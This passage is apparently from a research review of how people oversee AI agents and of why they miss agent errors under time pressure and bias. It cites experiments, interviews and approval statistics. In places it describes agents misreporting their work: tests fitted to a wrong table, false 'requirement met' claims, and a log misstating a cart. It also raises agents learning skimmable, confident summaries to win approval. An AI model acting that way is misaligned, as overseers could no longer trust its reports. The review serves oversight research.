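*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when the expert and the AI err in the same direction. The number of experts, the images and the countdown match those of the 2026 paper, so the 2024 paper is evidently another analysis of the same experiment and doesn't count as independent support.

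The researchers compared mistaken estimates where the AI had been within 15 points of the expert's first answer with those where it had been further away. In the close cases, the AI's coefficient was 0.60 and the expert's own was 0.25. In the distant cases, the AI's was 0.43 and the expert's own was 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI was close (3.87 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24). The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, in which experts favour advice that agrees with them and grow more confident in a shared mistake.

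That is plausible, but it can be sensible to discount advice that is far from one's own estimate. If an experienced pathologist sees about 20% tumour cells and the AI reports 80%, one of them has made a serious error, and the pathologist may have good reason to suspect the AI. The researchers also chose the two sets of cases differently. They kept a close case only if the pathologist's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the pathologist's final estimate were all wrong in the same direction, but applied no such rule to the distant cases.

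Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias but concluded that the pressure had weakened it. This conclusion rests on a coefficient that links the AI's distance from the first estimate to its distance from the final one. The coefficient was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. But someone who gives all advice a weight of *w* moves that fraction of the way from their first estimate to the AI's, which leaves 1 − *w* of the distance, so the coefficients correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.44. Hurried experts who trusted all advice more would produce the same drop without any change in their preference for advice that agrees with them. Rosbach and colleagues suggest something similar, that general reliance on the AI may have overshadowed confirmation bias.

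Earlier research they cite found mixed results. Time pressure made criminal investigators and people making legal judgments more likely to favour what they already believed, but it had no significant effect on software testers, whose work is the closest of the three to checking a coding agent.

### Does a deadline increase reliance?

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier paper from the same group, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), for the same increase in dependence, but also cite a 2022 paper that found less reliance when time was short.

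Results from luggage screening are also mixed. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images, with five or ten seconds per bag. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag contained a threat. The novices uncovered each image bit by bit with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much they searched. Those with less time searched less of the bags that contained no threat, but there was no evidence that they depended more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues suggest that their time limits were milder than in the earlier experiments, their aid less reliable and their task easier. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, which used a highly reliable aid, people searched less both when they were hurried and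 when they had the aid. People working with the aid always did worse than the aid alone.

A newer experiment comes closest to the pathology design. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The participants then saw the answer of a facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer in 17.7% of the two-second trials and 14.8% of the ten-second ones.

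This is a real increase in switching, but it need not mean more trust. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time when unhurried and 60% when hurried, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree with the system on 26% of the unhurried questions and 42% of the hurried ones. If they defer in half of the disagreements, they will switch on 13% of the unhurried questions and 21% of the hurried ones, even though they are equally willing to defer in both cases. Hua and colleagues also make this point, noting that hurried people had more wrong answers to change. The share of disagreements in which people defer would be a better measure of trust.

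The face experiment is inconclusive on whether hurried people accept more of the machine's errors. The system's wrong verdicts reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its initial level in the two-second trials and by 31% in the ten-second trials. However, there were only two such errors at each time limit, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among the pathologists, the number of errors didn't rise under time pressure. An earlier version of the face experiment, with an easier task, found no significant effects of this kind.

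The findings therefore conflict less than they appear to. Deadlines seem to increase reliance on an aid mainly when they impair people's own judgment and the aid is good, and relying on it more is then often the right response. It is still unclear whether deadlines also make people worse at rejecting bad advice. The countdowns are somewhat artificial, since working pathologists and reviewers of agents are usually short of time because many cases are waiting.

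### Starting with a language model or without one

In these experiments the AI gave a number or a one-word verdict, whereas a language model can argue for its answer and respond to questions. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to study seven documents and write an essay. As city councillors, the participants had to decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated if the city dropped its lawsuits. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and assessing sources.

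When people had 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot only for the first third averaged 3.80 points and those who had it throughout averaged 3.49, compared with 2.75 for those without it. With 30 minutes the pattern reversed, and people who had started without the chatbot tended to write better essays. The extra time barely helped those who had started with the chatbot, and they also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

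It therefore seems to matter whether people see the machine's view before or after forming their own, and the better order may depend on how much time they have. A reviewer with ten minutes might do best to read the agent's summary first, and one with half an hour to start with the trace. But the chatbot had all the documents, and in testing the researchers found no case where it misrepresented them. The experiment measured how well people reasoned with a sound assistant, so it can't show whether starting with the assistant makes people miss its errors.

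Most of the newer work doesn't put people under time pressure. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people revised their beliefs after AI recommendations over 160 rounds each, but the 60-second limit ran out in only 68 of more than 60,000 rounds. Some of this work still suggests that asking overseers whether they trust an agent may not show which of them will defer to it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people rated language models as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but donated no differently after advice from either, or after no advice.

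### Anchoring on the machine or on oneself

People who receive AI advice can anchor on the machine, giving up a correct judgment because it disagrees, or anchor on their own judgment, keeping a wrong answer when the machine is right. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs, separately measures how often people keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong and how often they give up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one.

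A rate of agreement can't show whether people were swayed by an AI's advice or would have reached the same judgment without it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or change it, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time. The paper argues that the assessment probably acts as an anchor. That may be so, but the officials never record their own judgment first, so nobody can tell how many of them it influenced. Someone who approves an agent's steps one by one works in much the same way, seeing each proposed step before recording a judgment.

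Anchoring on one's own judgment looks more like perseveration, because the person keeps the judgment after receiving a reason to doubt it. Anchoring on the machine can still lead to perseveration if the overseer goes on to defend the agent's explanation. Kruglanski's theory that hurried people freeze on an early answer would explain the pathologists' behaviour, because after two weeks they had probably forgotten most of their own estimates and so saw the AI's number first. The theory fits the face experiment less well, because those participants had given their own answers seconds earlier and still switched more often when hurried.

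A remedy that lowers trust in all advice makes people less likely to follow bad advice but more likely to discount good advice. If a warning about AI errors lowers the weight of advice from 0.5 to 0.3, the person who says 40 and gets advice of 60 will give a final answer of 46 instead of 50. If the truth is 40, the error shrinks from 10 points to 6, but if the truth is 60, it grows from 10 to 14. In the pathology experiment, the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234, so a general warning would have pushed the experts in the wrong direction slightly more often than in the right one.

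In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found this trade-off with a language model. They asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person gave a probability for their answer, talked to the model and then revised the probability. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right; it was right on three questions in four. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

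Talking to the model multiplied the odds people gave its answer by about 5.0 without these arguments and 2.9 with them. People who saw the arguments did better on questions where the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% without the arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant, and 73% was no higher than the model's own 75%. Their final probabilities were also less accurate by a standard score. The arguments seem to have made people more doubtful in general, and there was no clear sign that they helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

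Cognitive forcing designs, which make people reason for themselves before seeing the AI's answer, carry a similar risk, because a person who has committed to an answer may defend it. Grigorev overruled the agent's sound advice about separate infrastructure but accepted its destroy command. Deciding to trust the agent less in general might have kept him from accepting the command, but it would have encouraged him to overrule the advice.

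A better remedy would help people distinguish good advice from bad. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone answered correctly even though the model had originally chosen the wrong answer. In 40 of them, the person had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. These people changed their minds because of something they found, which is more useful to an overseer than simply trusting the model more or trusting it less.

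### One answer or a whole run

All of these tasks end with a final answer, and a tissue image doesn't change while the pathologist hesitates. An agent may keep working, so an overseer who delays a decision has often let it take the next few steps. Approving a step also changes what comes later. If the agent has edited ten files based on a mistaken plan, admitting the mistake means undoing all those edits. This gives the overseer a reason to keep believing in the plan, and the pathologists had no such reason to stick with a judgment.

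An agent also gives advice repeatedly. If a person's initial estimate is 40 and the agent's is 60, giving the agent's estimate a weight of 0.5 moves the person to 50. If two more messages repeat the agent's estimate and the person gives each the same weight, they move to 55 and then 57.5, which is 87.5% of the way to 60. That would be reasonable if the messages came from three independent advisers. But if an agent misread its task at the start, dozens of its later steps may agree only because they share that misreading, just as one dropped connection can produce several error messages.

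Seeking more evidence doesn't necessarily help either. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4, a stronger model, and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

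## Experiments on checking the work of AI agents

A person reviewing an agent's code can run it to see what it does, so they don't have to rely on what the agent writes about it. In several recent experiments, people checked an agent's work that contained errors the researchers knew about. The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues has the most detailed record of what people did before reaching a wrong verdict.

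### Code that passes its checks

Most of the 36 participants were intermediate Python programmers. Each asked a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that totals a member's charges. The agent edited the file directly, and participants could then read and change the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could move on. Participants could not see what these checks tested, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

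The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed the checks. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed. They readily found the visible faults, unsurprisingly, because they could not continue until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

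That percentage depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that merged back-to-back classes into one because of a single extra character ("<=" instead of "<"). Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

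In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence in the finished solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had not (4.30 vs. 4.12 in the first round, 4.22 vs. 3.94 in the second).

Participants judged their own effort better than their results. When asked how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, they gave themselves 4.14 on average after fixing a silent defect and 3.49 after missing one. The rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. (Long pauses in typing also went with success, but gaze and heart rate were not reliable signs.)

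### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues read the logs of all 71 attempts to see how far each person got. In 65, the participant did some checking beyond the automatic checks. In 40, the participant examined a risk connected with the task's requirements, and these 40 included all 35 attempts that produced exposing evidence.

| How far the checking got | Attempts | Defects fixed |
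|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks only | 6 | 0 |
| Extra checks, but only general ones | 23 | 0 |
| Fixed without a targeted check | 2 | 2 |
| Targeted check of a different risk | 5 | 0 |
| Exposing evidence produced but not recognised | 5 | 0 |
| Defect recognised | 30 | 26 |

A general check might mean rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its code. In the billing task, these checks would not necessarily reveal the missing refunds, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal them, because the balance should then be zero.

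In 34 of the 43 failures, then, participants never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. (These are not necessarily the same 34 in which they were highly confident.) Failures without such evidence aren't clearly attentional tunneling, since there is no sign in the logs that these people were absorbed in something else. The faulty code was on the screen all along, and a strong programmer could have found some of the defects by reading it. But for someone who can't follow the code, running it on the right input may be the only way to get usable evidence.

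The five attempts in which people produced the evidence but missed its meaning come closest to unheeded evidence. Someone who enters a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 and gets a balance of 50 has a result that shows the error. But this may not be perseveration. These participants may have misread the requirement or barely looked at the result, and because the researchers did not ask for a verdict before the test, nobody knows what they believed when they ran it.

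Four of these five attempts came in the first round. In the second, participants fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. The share of attempts with some extra checking stayed at about 91%, so they seem to have checked better rather than more often. Practice may explain the improvement, and so may the results they saw between the rounds, which showed them what they had missed more clearly than most working reviewers are shown. One participant concluded from those results that "there might be a trap in the questions".

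### After a visible failure

Overall, a visible failure made no difference to how often participants fixed silent defects. They fixed 39% of those that came before the failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. But they fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came immediately after the failure, and only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. If the order made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 5% of the time. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure prompts closer scrutiny and that a single success may be enough to end it.

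The result is fragile because only six people produced those 11 attempts, and their silent defect was always the last task of the round, when they may have been keen to finish. Only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups. Some defects were much harder than others, so a few hard ones among the 11 could explain much of the gap. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for each task's average success rate, but each average came from only 11 or 12 attempts.

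The published figures also disagree slightly. The 12 successes and 1 success add up to 13 out of 35, but the overall rate of 40% implies 14. If the extra success belongs with the 11 attempts, their success rate is 2 in 11, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

If the effect is real, it is a change in vigilance from one task to the next. It would not show that anyone stuck to a judgment about the current task.

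### People test what they already doubt

Reading a whole function takes time, so some researchers have proposed that people review short assertions instead. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether something is true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers ten assertions each, half of them wrong, and asked whether each correctly described a working function. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or not.

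Suppose nine in ten assertions are correct and a reviewer accepts correct and wrong ones at these rates. The reviewer's approval then raises the chance that an assertion is correct only from 90% to 93%, and 83% of the assertions the reviewer rejects are also correct. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now old models, wrote these assertions. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but people may also check less when mistakes are rarer. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking an AI system's work closely at first and later letting it work on its own.

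Programmers took 97 seconds on average to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to reject one. Kaufman and Murali infer that finding an error takes effort, but programmers may also spend the extra time after they have become suspicious. In a follow-up study, ten programmers talked through their reasoning and judged an assertion to be wrong 29 times. In 18 of these cases they worked through a counterexample, and 14 of those counterexamples confirmed a doubt they already had. The same caution applies to the coding experiment. People there spent nearly twice as long on the silent defects they fixed, no doubt partly because fixing a defect takes time.

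People who thought an assertion was right only occasionally looked for a counterexample, as one participant did when they said "let me think if I can break this." Not looking for one resembles confirmation bias, and it would explain why so many participants in the coding experiment never ran the test that mattered. It does not show perseveration, because someone who never looks has received no contrary evidence to disregard.

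Some assertions came with a comment in plain English. Kaufman and Murali had predicted that good comments would improve people's judgments, but they made no significant difference. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but people were clearly more confident with the incomplete comments (4.25 compared with 3.99). An incomplete summary may make reviewers feel that they have understood the code.

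Programmers did not always tend to accept the assertions. For one function, they rejected 82% of the wrong assertions but accepted only 18% of the correct ones, so they were evidently suspicious of anything written about it.

### Reading what the agent did

An agent that searches the web often leaves no code to run, so its overseer must rely more on the trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

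In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once and reviewed its work with the standard trace of text and screenshots. One of the nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of the ten recipe searches and ten of the twelve calculations of aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

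In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to a relevant section whose heading was already visible. In the aquarium task, only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Several participants said they looked into the details only if something in the final answer seemed wrong, so a plausible price gave them no reason to check. The programmers also needed a doubt before they would check.

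The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short written account with links to the supporting screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the task's requirements, marked those the agent had met, and set out the assumptions it had made. Participants correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the written account and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each design was tested on different tasks, though, so easier questions may explain some of the difference.

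Participants who accepted a wrong answer often cited the agent's sensible approach. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes the approach easy to see, but many of the errors were in how the agent carried out a single step. An overseer who already believed the agent was right could read every box and find nothing to contradict that belief.

In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the standard trace, and half of each set were wrong. The paper reports overall accuracy of 77% with the redesign and 73% with the standard trace. The counts in the first two rows of this table can be worked out from its averages for time and confidence.

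| | Standard trace | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign therefore did not help people catch any more errors. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster, although with so few participants that could be chance. They were also more confident in their judgments when they missed an error. The 95% confidence interval for this increase in confidence runs from almost zero to nearly two standard deviations, so its size is very uncertain.

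Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. The researchers had made the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. The extra confidence could also make a wrong verdict harder to correct later, because someone who is surer of it needs more contrary evidence to abandon it.

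### Watching only what the agent chose

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, apply the term "attentional tunneling" directly to agent oversight. Dark patterns are web designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks on websites that contained one of these designs and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, doing eight more. They could pause a recording, let it play to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement.

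Participants reported noticing no manipulation after 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Several said they had looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Attention could well narrow like this when an agent makes the first selection, but the percentages are weak evidence for it, because each comes from about 176 answers and chance could easily produce a gap of seven percentage points. The researchers also did not record where people looked.

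It is also unclear whether participants paid too much attention to the agent's choice, as Wickens's definition of tunneling requires. With the agent, people avoided the manipulation more often for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. They frequently stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, which protected them even from tricks they had not recognised. A person who watches only what the agent does may miss a cheaper product elsewhere on the page but still notice the step that would have harmed them most.

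### When checking causes the stress

Checking an AI system's work may itself be stressful. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's summary of an experiment by Fan, Liu and colleagues, describes 60 people who worked on three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI to three kinds of help from the same model: suggestions within the code, a chat window and a structured way of prompting. AI help reduced the workload, made people faster and improved their code. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and an index of "verification load" partly explained the increase.

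The index combines failures, the time until the code first compiles, repeated rewriting, pauses and switches between activities. A tired programmer would also fail, pause and switch more, so fatigue may raise the index as well as result from the difficulties it measures. The participants used assistants rather than agents, and the researchers measured stress without imposing it. The experiment therefore can't show whether stress makes people worse at revising a verdict. It does raise the possibility that a long review session creates some of the stress that affects later reviews.

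### Tracking a belief as evidence arrives

All these experiments recorded a verdict once, after the person had finished checking. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) comes closer to measuring perseveration because it follows the same people's beliefs over many trials. It reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 tasks on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. For each task, participants saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it and found out whether it was correct. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be correct in future. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, the estimate did not change.

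The original analysis, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), found that people moved their estimates about half as far as Bayes's rule implies. This sounds like the overseer in the introductory example who gives each anomaly too little weight. In the reanalysis, however, people mostly left their estimate unchanged, and when they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as the rule implies. The 95% figure excludes every trial in which the estimate stayed the same, so it doesn't prove that people reason well once they start to revise.

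Leaving an estimate alone was often nearly correct. The researchers' Bayesian calculation treats a person's initial belief as if it came from some number of earlier trials. For someone who starts at 80% with the equivalent of ten trials, a success should raise the estimate to (8 + 1)/11, or 82%, and a failure should lower it to 8/11, or 73%. A person who answers in round numbers would reasonably stay at 80% after the success. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged answer may hide a small change of mind, and can also come from rounding or tiredness. They found that how far the outcome was from the previous estimate predicted whether people changed the estimate, which is consistent with people skipping small revisions.

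The question was also about the AI's general reliability. An overseer can stop believing that today's run is going well while still believing that the agent is right 80% of the time. Grigorev needed to revise a belief about which resources one command would delete.

### The experiment that is missing

A search of work published up to December 2026 found no experiment that varied stress or deadlines while people reviewed an agent's work. It also found none that asked people for a verdict on an agent's run and then tracked whether the verdict changed as contrary evidence arrived. The lack of both kinds of experiment is the largest gap in the evidence about overseers who lock onto a judgment.

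Some experiments timed participants, but in ways that can't show the effect of time pressure. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a timer turned red after five minutes with both designs, so there was no untimed group for comparison. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study how people review code labelled as AI-written. The researchers shortened the code so that participants could finish comfortably within the ten-minute limit.

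Other evidence about hurry is indirect. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), people at hackathons, where teams build software against the clock, said they stopped reviewing AI code in small pieces, as they usually did, and accepted larger contributions that they checked less carefully. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites earlier research linking time pressure to hasty inspection and missed defects in code review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for people who build and run them, bases its discussion of time pressure on Rosbach and colleagues' work with pathologists, and acknowledges that the setting is "not software review". All this makes it likely that hurried people check less, but whether they also cling to a verdict after seeing evidence against it is a separate question.

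A proper test would have to be much larger than the coding experiment, in which participants failed to recognise exposing evidence in 14% of the attempts that produced it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate under a deadline, researchers would need about 130 attempts that produced the evidence with the deadline and 130 without. Only about half of all attempts in the experiment produced it, so researchers would have to run more than 500 in total, compared with the experiment's 71.

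The researchers could halve that number by giving everyone the evidence at a set moment, for example by revealing the trace in parts. Before and after the decisive part, reviewers would estimate the chance that the agent was failing. The researchers would also need a comparison group that sees the same trace but gives no estimate until the end. If the comparison group recognises the failure and the reviewers who committed early do not, committing early probably caused the error. If neither group recognises it, the evidence may have been too hard to read.

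## Interviews and usage records from people who oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly in their jobs, and 12 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers described what oversight meant to them and what they did before, during and after an agent's run.

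The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds of work. Developers set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They planned the task with the agent, often breaking it into pieces small enough to test separately. They watched the agent while it worked, and they reviewed the result. Watching was by far the least common of the four. Most developers never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who opened a log usually skimmed it. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and ended before there was much to watch.

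That may have changed as agents have taken on longer tasks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. But respondents may have counted an occasional glance as watching.

### Shortcuts that settle the question early

The developers interviewed used shortcuts to review finished work. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer read only the plan and the final result, and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." The researchers regard these habits as necessary adaptations to the amount of material, which is probably true for most runs.

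Overseers who judge an agent's work by its plan can settle on a judgment early. Suppose a developer spends twenty minutes agreeing a plan with an agent to change how a shop calculates refunds. The plan is good, so the developer expects good work. Halfway through, the agent can't find the refunds table and uses a similar one. The trace records the switch, but the developer doesn't open it because the plan already seems to show what the agent did. The agent's summary follows the plan's headings, and the tests pass because the agent wrote them to fit the wrong table. The developer takes both as signs that the work is good, though neither could have shown otherwise.

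*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests how many faults an overseer would miss by reviewing only the plan. Its researchers had an AI model, Claude, read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and locate the original fault in each. In 37 runs the fault entered during task setup or planning, so even a perfect review of the plan could have caught at most those 37. In the other 58 it entered during other work, such as carrying out a step or interpreting a result. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, so an overseer reading it would usually have had something to find. All of these runs failed, so they can't show how often a good plan leads to good work.

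Passing tests are some evidence that an agent's change is correct. If one in ten of the agent's changes contains a defect and the tests catch half of all defects, a pass lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to about 5%. But if the tests are based on the same misunderstanding that caused the defect, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. Agreement between agents can mislead in the same way. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar. That is reasonable only to the extent that the two agents make different mistakes.

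Admitting that a run has gone wrong can also mean a lot of extra work. Developers said in interviews that they had to review the code again after every fix, because the agent might have changed something else. One had found that correcting an agent did not get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. But none of the developers described sticking with a failing run to avoid this work.

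### Approving almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check, infers that many people approve them by reflex. The gap has other possible explanations. Most requests are for harmless commands, a plan gives people more to disagree with, and rejecting a plan may only be a way of asking for changes. Still, the figures fit the interviews, in which developers argued over the plan and paid less attention to the steps.

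Anthropic also ran a test with a known right answer. It showed 1,053 paid testers one plainly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and 86% approved it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most users.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between the user's messages.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving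 each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but interruptions would probably rise even if people paid no more attention than before. Users who no longer get requests can't refuse them, so they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

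Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found more resistance, with users often objecting to the agent's work rather than simply accepting it. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. An AI model did the classifying, so the figures are approximate.

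People can only object to what they notice, however. When the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code in a session, users pushed back about as often as when they shared the writing. In those agent-written sessions, users kept more of the agent's lines (65%, compared with 56%), and an automatic scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line. Baumann and colleagues caution that users may have kept more code because it was better or because they examined it less. The security flaws are weak evidence that they examined it less, although people may also let agents write everything mainly in projects where security matters less.

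Reviewing an agent's code carefully does not seem to make developers more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. A developer with good reason to believe the code is fine may therefore have almost no evidence that the agent did nothing else.

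For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more about agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true figure is higher. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may be tired of being asked.

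Organisations that deploy agents face the same uncertainty about their reviewers. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, reports that 74% of deployed systems rely on human evaluation, counting checks during development as well as in daily use. Some teams have an AI model score each output, send the doubtful ones to experts and select a random sample of the confident ones for review. The random sample can turn up errors that nobody had reason to suspect.

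### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who review an agent's work get less practice doing it themselves and lose skill. An agent that seldom needs help also gives them little reason to stay alert. When a rare failure comes, the person who must handle it is out of practice and has lost track of what the agent is doing. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make it worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

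Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation. But developers share the worry. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, surveyed 21 experienced users. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of their own codebase, and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. One developer in the Microsoft interviews spent a long time on a tiny change, something like a font size, because the agent had written the code.

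But people can be unfamiliar with a program without having lost the ability to judge programs, and a colleague's code would have been unfamiliar too. To show a loss of ability, researchers would have to test how well the same people find faults before and after months of using agents, and compare them with people who had worked without agents. Unfamiliarity alone may still be enough to keep someone from revising a failing judgment, because a person who doesn't know how the code works has fewer other explanations to consider when the first one fails.

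One reply is that people should check a reliable agent less. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. When its own staff used the agent, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

A simple calculation partly supports the reply. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches every fault, and each catch saves an hour of repairs. If one step in 30 is faulty, a check saves two minutes on average, which is more than it takes. If the agent improves to one faulty step in 600, a check saves only six seconds on average, and the overseer is right to stop. But if a fault would delete a live database that takes a thousand hours to rebuild, a check at that same fault rate saves 100 minutes on average.

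Checking less makes sense, then, only if people keep checking the dangerous steps. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But Wu and colleagues found that developers working on safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types.

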